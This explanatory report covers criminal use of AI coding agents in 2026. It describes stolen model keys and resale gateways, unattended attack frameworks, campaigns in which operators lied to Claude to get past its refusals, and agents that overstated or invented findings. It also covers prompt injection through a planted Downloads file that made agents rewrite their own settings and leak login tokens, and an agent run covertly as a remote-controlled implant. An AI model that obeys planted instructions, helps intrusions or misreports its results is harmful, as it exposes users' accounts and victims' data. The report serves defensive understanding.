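Google describes the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Attackers can avoid that cost by stealing an access key, a long secret code that a paying customer's software sends with each request so the provider can identify the customer. Whoever holds the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Security specialists call this LLMjacking, a word that researchers at Sysdig coined in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

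In a report of 2 November 2026, Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, described several cases from that year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, across the Americas and Asia Pacific. Some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and the worst bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. In several incidents, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had switched off.

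The speed comes from automation. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with costs of nearly $1 million, or about $2 per request. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to GPT-6 Astra, according to the programmer Willison. At that price, $2 would pay for about 200,000 tokens, far more than a person would type into a chatbot. Coding agents, however, resend a long conversation at every step, so heavy use by agents would be consistent with the cost. Business Standard (2026) reports a faster case from the security company CrowdStrike, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

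People who break in often don't use the access themselves. Middlemen, whom Google calls "LLM Mixers", run gateways that pool stolen keys, measure each subscriber's use and sell access to criminals. One of them, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of models that would legitimately cost $100 to $250, and Google believes the service could profit only with stolen keys. Others charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, and some also offer jailbroken models. LB.ua mentions discounts of up to 97% and sellers who replace accounts for free if the provider blocks them.

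Intruders sometimes run the relay on the victim's own systems. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who set up public relays and sold access to them under a new brand name. The relays accepted requests in the formats of several leading models, so a buyer's harness could connect to one as easily as to a legitimate company gateway.

Demand seems to be rising faster than supply. The average price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Thieves have adapted their programs for stealing browser passwords to also look for the files where coding assistants keep access keys and model settings. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI services between December 2025 and January 2026. The companies behind these figures sell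 security products and have some interest in alarming people, but the bills are easy to check because the victims received them.

Anthropic describes attackers who use stolen keys themselves. During one intrusion, affiliates of the ShinyHunters group took an AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software spread its requests across the keys to mix them with the owners' normal traffic. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform.

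A Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking companies planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then gave the group the vendor's keys for several providers. The group's attacks switched automatically from its own keys to the stolen ones. It then tried the same methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Anthropic says the keys in all these cases came from customers' systems, not its own.

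Anthropic points out that attackers can sell a stolen key, use it for computing power and hide behind it. The last use matters most for monitoring. The provider still sees each request, and its model can still refuse, but the requests appear to come from an innocent company. If the provider suspends the account, the victim loses its service while the attacker moves to the next key. Stolen access is also unreliable. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Some resellers cheat their customers by secretly substituting a different model.

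### How much the harness adds to a fixed model

If a good harness makes any model much better, a copy of that harness is valuable even to an attacker who has only a weaker model. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and the gains depend a lot on the model.

Some differences between harnesses are large. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ran one fixed model in five off-the-shelf harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. The model's score ranged from 0.33 to 0.61 out of 1 depending on the harness. The earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses points the same way. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also found large gaps between harnesses for the same model on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but concluded that agents still need a strong model. Some of those gaps may reflect how much effort each team put into its leaderboard entry.

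Other researchers found that a harness mostly changes how many tokens an agent uses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared harnesses while holding the model fixed. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, but the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest of those gaps was clearly more than chance. *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

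The strength of the model explains part of the disagreement. *Self-Harness* (2026) improved the harness automatically without changing the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 18.0% to 36.7%, and the much stronger GLM-5 from 46.1% to 57.0%. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) tried a similar search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8% of a newer version of the test in a standard harness. None of the ten alternative harnesses beat that score. Ten is a small number, and a longer search might have found a better one, but the pattern makes sense because weaker models make more of the basic mistakes that a harness can prevent.

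A model also keeps some of its habits when the harness changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, running each model in three harnesses. GLM-5.3 spent 30% to 58% of its time testing, building and checking code in every harness, while Inkling spent about half its time reading and searching. All three models had roughly double the odds of solving a task when they ran tests after their last edit. A harness can encourage this final testing, but some models do it more readily than others.

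A well-made harness therefore helps an attacker most when a frontier provider has banned them and they fall back on a small open-weight model. It helps less if they have stolen access to a frontier model. The 40-fold difference in tokens wouldn't matter much to an attacker with stolen access, because the victim pays for the tokens, but it would matter to someone running a model on their own hardware, where wasted tokens mean hours of waiting.

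The most striking pair of scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that has little to do with hacking, in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% and 62.7% in September.

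The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same bare interface so that the scores compare models fairly. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which lets the model build on earlier work. Willison notes that it was also cheaper to run, at $19,000 against $26,000 for the September tests. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, reports a bigger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%.

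An attacker can learn very little from these gains. The games reward a player for remembering rules and positions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept compact notes on objects, coordinates and unfinished plans. A hacker's agent needs memory too, but it also has to find a flaw in real software, get past defences and avoid detection. The hacker's agent in the Unit 42 case could remember what it had tried but still failed, because the servers it chose weren't vulnerable to the attack. An ordinary coding agent also wouldn't improve by 30 points if an attacker gave it the features of the adapted harness, since agents such as Codex already carry the conversation forward between requests.

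Other benchmarks measure hacking ability directly. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores compare two models, so they don't show how much a better harness would add. Judging by Talos's logs, the attacker's skill seems to matter at least as much. Novices got programs that more or less worked but that they couldn't fix or improve, while skilled attackers used the same kinds of tools to build whole platforms for breaking into systems.

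## Running the agent unattended

An agent that never asks permission still stops when it finishes a task, and a person then has to give it another. Skilled attackers build platforms that also reduce this work. Their goal is unattended operation, in which an agent takes many steps with no person approving or watching them.

### Degrees of autonomy

At the lowest level of autonomy, the harness shows a person every command and waits for approval, so the agent can work no faster than the person reads.

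At the middle degree of autonomy, a person sets a goal and reviews the results, and the agent picks the steps in between. Anthropic calls the criminal version "vibe hacking". An operator asks for something general, such as whatever data a stolen password can reach. The agent examines the victim's systems, writes and runs scripts, summarises what it found and tries again. The operator very often doesn't understand those systems.

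Fully unattended agents start on a schedule or in response to an event. This requires three things that the basic agent loop lacks. The agent needs stored instructions, because nobody is there to type any. It needs memory between sessions, because the model receives only what the harness sends it and would otherwise repeat earlier work. Something outside the agent, such as a timer, also has to restart it. Companies use the same parts for harmless jobs like nightly testing, and none of the parts requires an altered harness. Help Net Security reports that Google found an exposed criminal server containing files of instructions and accumulated knowledge, a folder for memory, and a system for managing more than 23,800 stolen keys and other secrets.

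One operation can mix these degrees of autonomy across its stages, which include choosing a target, finding a way in, spreading through the network, taking the data and turning it into money. The Russian-speaking group that stole an AI vendor's keys had one workflow in which an operator set the scope for each target before launching the agents, and another in which agents attacked live web applications without supervision. Calling an attack "fully autonomous" therefore means little unless the stages are specified.

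### Goals from a person, steps from the agent

The case that made autonomous hacking a public issue belongs mostly to the middle degree. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded. Anthropic then banned the accounts.

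MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, reports that Claude Code worked at nearly every stage of the campaign, from scouting the targets to stealing data. The operators split each attack into small tasks and lied to the model about who they were, which got them past its refusals. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to decide when to move from scouting to attacking and which data to keep.

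Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let another company check the story or look for the same attackers. Anthropic admitted in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

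The percentage is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. It measures how much of the activity came from the AI, including useless activity, and counts choosing a target and running a routine scan as comparable work. The basic claim, that people pointed Claude Code at targets and let it carry out most of the steps, looks much stronger now because other researchers have recovered similar records without Anthropic's help.

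The research group OALABS published the best of those records in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker had put Claude Code and Codex on a compromised server, where the researchers found the logs of more than 1,000 sessions. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* says the logs contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any recorded policy violations. OALABS had so many logs that it used Claude to write a program to help analyse them.

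Claude Code ran most of the attacks. The attacker often gave it only a vague request, and Claude looked up the exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The attacker was a novice but easily got past most of the agents' guardrails, which partly answers Tentler.

The agents didn't make the novice attacker any more careful. Fadilpašić reports that the logs revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa. The logs also show that, in the 14 breaches, the attacker ran more than 70 sessions for every company. This suggests that the attacker kept returning with new requests, although the agents may have started some of the sessions themselves.

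More experienced criminals worked the same way and got through far more data. After breaking into a software provider, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

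### Work that continued without its owners

Two espionage groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report automated parts of their work more thoroughly. The first, GTG-20006, is the Russian-speaking group that customised Claude Code through its skills. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and military drone makers.

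The group's agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the detections stopped. Other workflows set up phishing sites, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to improve the skills when a workflow needed refining.

Claude acted less independently in the intrusions, running commands on victims' systems and moving through their networks under the operators' direction. The group stole mail records from at least eight organisations, a drone maker's complete software kit for a vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

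Anthropic argues that this reverses the usual balance of effort between attackers and defenders. When security companies learned to recognise a tool, they used to slow the attacker down because someone had to write a new one. Agents can now rewrite the tools, perhaps faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic says this holds "at least in theory", and the caution is sensible because a rebuilt program may get past a scanner that looks for known files but still behave suspiciously when it runs.

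The second group, GTG-10007, came closer to the highest degree. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They used all three parts that unattended work needs. A lead agent divided the work among many others. Target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions carried over from one session to the next. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect public material such as military doctrine and government contract postings, and a separate process summarised and scored what they found.

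The group also had agents searching continuously for unknown flaws in network security products. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Agents overstate their findings, so some of these may not be real, but the operators confirmed several flaws in another security product in their own laboratory.

GTG-10007 targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and got into a retailer's live systems. Some of the collection and research ran while the operators were away, but they took part themselves when the automated attacks found a way into a system. They left tasks unattended longest when a mistake would do little harm, such as downloading public documents or testing an attack on their own copy of a product.

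### Google's two findings

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" on real targets. Two days later, Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised Anthropic's view that the people behind such attacks were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic was describing attacks with some unsupervised stages, while Google probably meant attacks that run unsupervised from start to finish. The companies also see different attackers.

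By 16 November, Google had found an exposed server holding a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI agents to both commercial and locally run models. Help Net Security reports that a Russian comment on the server described the system as a pilot. Records of victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

The system worked from software updates. When the maker of a popular web application publishes a security patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and people who haven't installed the patch remain vulnerable. exploit_agent compared the versions to look for the flaw, wrote code to exploit it and launched the attack. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first case her team had identified in which an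 attacker automated all of these steps, up to gaining unauthorised access.

Otto (2026) went further in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, saying that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". But the words he quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing hidden access points, but their presence doesn't show that an agent decided when to use them. A person had to set up the system and give it access to models, and probably chose the kind of website to attack. Google doesn't describe an agent deciding what to do with the stolen data.

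Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, so it doesn't seem to regard exploit_agent as the final stage. The server held data stolen from victims, so some of the operator's attacks worked, though not necessarily the automated ones.

Turning patches into attacks suits an unattended agent unusually well. The agent can see from each patch where to look, a new patch can start the next round of work, and the agent can test its code by running it. The agent in the Unit 42 case, by contrast, had to decide which products were worth attacking, and it chose badly.

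Even so, many attempts fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI probably wrote them. Defenders had to check each one, but an attacker with an automated system can discard the failures and needs only one that works.

Google also reported that attackers had used language models in August against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. The models tested known flaws, compiled lists of targets and helped to attack hundreds of organisations. In most of the other cases people drew up the target lists themselves, although here a person had presumably chosen PaperCut first.

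### Frameworks built for attack

The operator of exploit_agent had an attack framework, a harness designed for breaking into systems rather than editing code. Security testers publish such frameworks for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals can download the same software instead of writing their own.

ARTEX, the most notorious, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) names its developer as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua. An operator describes a goal in words, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands with little further input. ARTEX has no model of its own and can use almost any. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, because they were capable and fairly cheap and showed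 no guardrails when the attacker presented the work as penetration testing.

In an alert issued on 13 November, the FBI said that malicious use of ARTEX began no later than August and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in less than three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

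Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. But the text of the FBI alert, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, gives that figure only for attempted sign-ins. The figure measures how widely the attackers could try to sign in, which automation makes easier, and gives little indication of how many attempts succeeded.

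Li denied any responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and took the project down on 8 October. Like the takedowns after the Claude Code leak, this had very little effect, and copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search of internet records from June to late November that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count shows how far ARTEX has spread but not how many criminals use it.

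Amazon's security team watched ARTEX agents operating on decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. Some of them were hunting for access keys to commercial AI models, and the stolen keys paid for the model use that found more keys. An operation like that can run for a long time without its operators paying for more model use. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the framework was ARTEX, and that it couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have done on systems it didn't monitor.

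On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to autonomous attack frameworks in general. The notice covers campaigns since October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The American cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency identified the attackers. According to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department. American agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it.

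ARTEX is one of many such tools. Google saw attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI, both open source, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Other attackers build their own. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who ran 12 agents against organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries.

An attacker who can use these frameworks or an ordinary open-source agent has little reason to modify a coding agent for private use. The frameworks also include attack tools and instructions, which the attacker would have to add to a fork of Claude Code.

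### What people kept for themselves

The attackers used a mix of ordinary coding agents and their own software. There is no record of an attacker modifying the coding agent itself in any of the operations below.

| Operation | Harness | What people still did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code, inside a framework the attackers built | Chose targets, approved the main steps, checked results | Anthropic detected it |
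| The novice in the OALABS logs | Claude Code and Codex | Set goals, usually vague ones | The attacker's logs stayed on a compromised server |
| GTG-20006 | Claude Code with customised skills | Directed the intrusions, refined the skills | Anthropic detected it |
| GTG-10007 | Teams of agents using Claude | Built the workflows, joined in during intrusions | Anthropic detected it |
| exploit_agent | A multi-agent framework | Set up the system and supplied model access | The operator left a server exposed |
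| ARTEX campaigns | A purpose-built, open-source framework | Set objectives and supervised | Investigations of attacks, decoys and exposed control panels |

In the operations Anthropic reported in September, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI's December notice similarly describes people picking the targets and supervising the runs.

Attackers have good reasons to keep doing those jobs themselves. The choice of target determines the purpose of the attack, such as gathering intelligence on Ukraine or stealing customer records worth a ransom. Checking matters because a model that reports made-up passwords to its operator will also do so when nobody is reading its output. A person can also spot the one valuable document in hundreds of gigabytes, though GTG-10007 had already started to automate that by scoring what its agents collected.

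Making money also seems to depend on people. ShinyHunters affiliates sent extortion demands and put stolen data on a public website to press a victim to pay. The group that attacked AI vendors had earlier sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. An agent could write the messages, but someone has to judge how much a victim will pay and take the risk of collecting it. Stolen AI keys are the exception because an agent can use them directly to get more computing, without a buyer or a negotiation. This may be why the ARTEX key thefts could sustain themselves.

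Setting targets and reviewing results takes much less time than carrying out an attack, so one person can now run many attacks. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reports that a single operator ran 66 operations in 16 days, about four a day, and reached 48 systems. At that pace, a person probably does little to supervise each attack. VULONE sells security products, but it based its account on the operator's own exposed server.

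### Why these cases are known

Nearly all of these operations were discovered because a model provider saw the requests or the operator was careless, so the known cases are a skewed sample.

Anthropic can describe GTG-10007 in detail because the group used Claude, but it would not have seen an ARTEX operator using DeepSeek, which the FBI says is the more common choice. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and says those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A reader who treated them as typical would overestimate how many attackers run teams of agents.

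A larger sample has a similar problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they orchestrate AI, not in technical skill. That could well be true, but the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and an account that sends thousands of requests through many agents is easier to notice than that of a skilled hacker who asks an occasional question.

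Carelessness also biases the record. Coding agents log what their users type, as in the logs Cisco Talos studied, so an attacker who uses an agent leaves a fuller record than one who works by hand. An unattended agent can cause the exposure itself, as the hacker's agent did in the Unit 42 case. The recovered logs probably overrepresent novices and people who left their agents alone for too long.

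A skilled attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware and deletes the logs would avoid both routes. Investigators would see only the traces left on the victim's systems, which might look much like those of an ordinary automated script. More capable operations may exist, and the known ones don't show what the strongest models could do for an attacker. Anthropic's cases all involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which it attributes to their safeguards.

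## Tampering with an agent that someone else uses

An attacker who runs their own agent has to supply the software, find a model and break in. Taking over a coding agent that already works on a developer's machine saves much of that effort. The agent can read the company's code and has a working account with a model provider, and the machine often holds passwords for other systems.

Some attackers alter the program itself. *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one example. Other attackers leave the program file alone and change something it depends on.

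| What the attacker controls | What stays genuine | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in a project that the victim downloads | The program and the model | Researchers demonstrated it, and Anthropic fixed three flaws |
| Settings in a company's own code | The program and the model | Google reports real intrusions |
| The victim's credentials, plus a hidden service that keeps starting the agent | The program, the model and the model endpoint | Laboratory test only |
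| The route to the model, through a reseller | At most the program | Anthropic reports real victims |
| The model's parameters | The program and its settings | Laboratory tests only |

### Why settings behave like code

In most software, settings change the program's appearance or default behaviour, but a coding agent's settings can also name commands for the harness to run. For example, a team that wants code reformatted after every edit can put the formatting command in Claude Code's project settings. The settings can also list external tools, which the harness starts as separate programs, and set the address of the model endpoint.

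These settings often sit in the project folder so that the whole team shares them. Anyone with permission to edit the project can therefore change the settings for everyone who downloads it afterwards. *Claude Code z krytycznymi lukami*, a Polish account of research by the security company Check Point, lists several ways to exploit this. An attacker could slip malicious settings into an innocent-looking contribution, publish an attractive tutorial or starter project, or use one compromised account inside a company to infect all of its code.

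The harness can run a command from the settings before the model has read anything, so the model has no chance to refuse. In Claude Code, the user's main chance to object is the prompt about trusting the folder. Check Point's researchers concluded that "configuration files effectively become part of the execution layer". Developers have learned to be wary of running a stranger's program, but many would open a stranger's project to look at it.

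Code editors already had this problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* describes emails that offered developers a job or a paid review and linked to a coding assignment. Each assignment contained a hidden file that used a legitimate editor feature to run as soon as the developer opened the folder. With coding agents, such a file can also change the model endpoint and, with it, the user's account.

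### Three flaws in Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 25 February 2026) described three ways a downloaded project could get past Claude Code's trust question. Anthropic had fixed all three by then.

One flaw in Claude Code let a project's settings run commands at the start of a session. The user saw a trust prompt that mentioned running files with their permission, but Claude Code ran these commands without asking for separate approval. The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026) reports a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and a fix in September 2025.

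A related flaw, CVE-2025-59536, also scored 8.7. It let a project approve its own external tools, so Claude Code started them immediately. In the researchers' demonstration, a calculator opened on top of the trust question before anyone had answered it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in October 2025.

The flaw with the lowest score, CVE-2026-21852 at 5.3, could expose the user's access key. A project could set the attacker's server as the model endpoint, and Claude Code sent requests there, possibly including the key, before asking whether the user trusted the project. The Hacker News dates the fix to January 2026. The Polish account dates the fix to 28 December 2025 and the catalogue entry to 21 January, so The Hacker News probably used the date of the entry.

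The flaw scored only 5.3 because it leaked information and did not run code on the developer's machine. But an attacker may gain more from the key than from the machine. According to Check Point, one stolen key in a shared workspace could let an attacker read, change or delete the team's files there and run up charges.

A developer had almost no chance of noticing the leak. Opening the project could expose the key even if they answered no to the trust question. The hostile address was in a readable text file, but only someone who already knew about the risk would have looked for it before starting the agent. Once the agent had started, the first sign might have been unfamiliar usage on the bill.

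OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook*, an entry in a database of software flaws, listed CVE-2025-59536 as not known to be exploited as of 5 November 2026. That is mildly reassuring, since a strange program on a developer's machine leaves traces. A lack of reported cases would be weaker evidence that no one exploited the key leak, which needed only a few requests to an outside address.

Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* reports that Codex, like Anthropic's agent, started external tools named in a project's files without asking. Codex also didn't check whether a tool's command had changed, so an attacker could get harmless settings accepted and replace them later. OpenAI released a fix in August 2025, 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw.

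### How much one question can cover

Since the fixes, Claude Code waits for the user's answer before starting a project's external tools or contacting the model endpoint. Once the user answers yes, the project's settings can still do a great deal.

As a test, the security company Tego AI (2026) built a project that made Claude Code read a file from elsewhere on the computer and include it in the first request to the model. The user saw only the trust question. Tego AI also notes that, as was already known, a project's settings can still send Claude Code's requests to a host that the project's author chooses.

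Anthropic closed the report without treating the reported behaviour as a flaw. In its view, the trust question is the security boundary, and a user who answers yes has already given the project broad permission to read, edit and run things. Tego AI accepts that Anthropic applied its rule consistently but objects to the rule, because a single click grants all these permissions before the user has seen anything the project does.

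Anthropic's rule is clear, and a separate question about every setting would bring back approval fatigue. But the objection is a good one, because most people can't make the judgement that the trust question requires. Developers usually download a project to find out what is in it. Claude Code users are much more likely to reject a detailed plan than a routine permission prompt, so the trust question would probably work better if it showed more about the commands and addresses in the settings.

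### An agent that changes its own settings

An attacker can also try to get the agent to make the change. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that a file in the Downloads folder of a Forever Security customer's computer contained instructions for coding agents, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. The instructions directed Codex to install a malicious package, and Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval.

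Forever's researchers then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. When a user opened Codex in the downloads folder after having worked there before, the agent changed its own settings and ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command, in any project. Deleting the original file would not have undone the change.

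Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, in which they described the attacker's server as a company gateway and asked the agent to save its address as the model endpoint. Claude Code did so in about half of the tests. Anthropic says that its default classifier blocks such changes, so the success rate may depend heavily on how the user has set up approvals.

The redirected requests contained the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in. The researchers used it to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. The false endpoint also let them run code, because a server posing as the model can request any command. They could have the agent run these commands with its sandbox off.

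A Claude Code user might have seen a request to approve the change, which looked like routine company set-up. After that, the screen would have looked normal as long as the attacker's server gave plausible answers. An employee who knew that the company had no gateway, or knew the gateway's real address, could have caught the attack.

### Altered settings inside company code

Real attackers have since used the settings route. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected North Korean group that it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) mentions multiple intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

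The attackers first posed as recruiters to approach employees, using profile photos that carried Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated images. They then sent their targets to fake meeting sites, which reported a technical problem and prompted them to run a "diagnostic" script that gave the attackers access.

They then moved into the companies' internal repositories, the shared code that developers copy to their own machines. Help Net Security reports that they changed the agent settings there so that starting Claude Code downloaded SOMBERMEME, a backdoor that gives an intruder continuing access. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that developers who fetched the altered code and opened Claude Code in it infected their own machines.

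The attackers apparently didn't need to exploit a flaw. Google's report, as quoted by Hindustan Times, refers to "native AI agent execution hooks", the built-in feature that runs commands at set moments. The fixes to Claude Code's question about trusting a project would have helped very little, because the project belonged to the developer's own employer and it was sensible to answer yes.

Attackers who are already inside a company can reach more of its developers by tampering with their coding agents. One edit to a shared repository can affect every developer who works on it, including those whose machines the attackers couldn't otherwise enter. In a cryptocurrency company, some of those developers may be able to move money or change the code that moves it.

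A developer starting work would probably have noticed nothing, since Claude Code would open as usual while the download ran. The change to the settings was easier to see. Shared repositories normally record who changed which file and when, and a reviewer who read the altered lines could have found a command that fetched something from outside. However, reviewers tend to focus on the product's code, and a small change to an assistant's settings looks routine.

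The attackers also hid their movements between systems by creating GitHub access tokens named after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant. An administrator reviewing the tokens could easily mistake them for part of a tool the company had bought.

### A developer's agent under remote control

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used the agent to deliver a separate backdoor. In November 2026, the security company Darktrace tested on a simulated company network whether the agent itself could serve as the backdoor. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test.

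The test assumed that the attacker had already broken into a developer's machine and found the user's Claude credentials there. A small program located Claude Code, collected the credentials and set up a background service that kept starting the agent with its permission prompts off.

The attacker also needed a way to send orders and receive results. Malware usually contacts a server that the attacker runs, and defenders look for those connections. Darktrace's researchers instead created three text files in a feature of Anthropic's platform that lets agents remember things between sessions. Each new Claude Code process recorded in the first file that it was running, read a job from the second, did the work and wrote the results in the third. The operator read the results and wrote the next job in plain English.

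The operator sent nine jobs. Over the course of them, the agent:

- mapped the local network and found employees' names and a password on a file server that required no login
- worked out 190 possible usernames, tried the password against them and found the account it belonged to
- used that account to find a 1 GB file, split it into three pieces and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage.

Once the agent was running, every instruction, result and stolen file went through the same Anthropic address that Claude Code uses for ordinary work. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, said the attack involved no vulnerability, no refusal by the model and no "strange destination". The names and passwords were fictitious, and Darktrace has not seen anyone use the technique on real victims.

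The result is less alarming than it sounds because the attacker already controls the developer's machine. Someone who can install a background service there could install ordinary remote-control software, which is quicker and doesn't depend on a model's cooperation. Hijacking the agent gives the attacker concealment on the network and an assistant that works out the commands for each job. But the orders and the stolen data pass through Anthropic's servers, where an investigator could later find them. Darktrace also sells the kind of defence it recommends, software that detects unusual behaviour.

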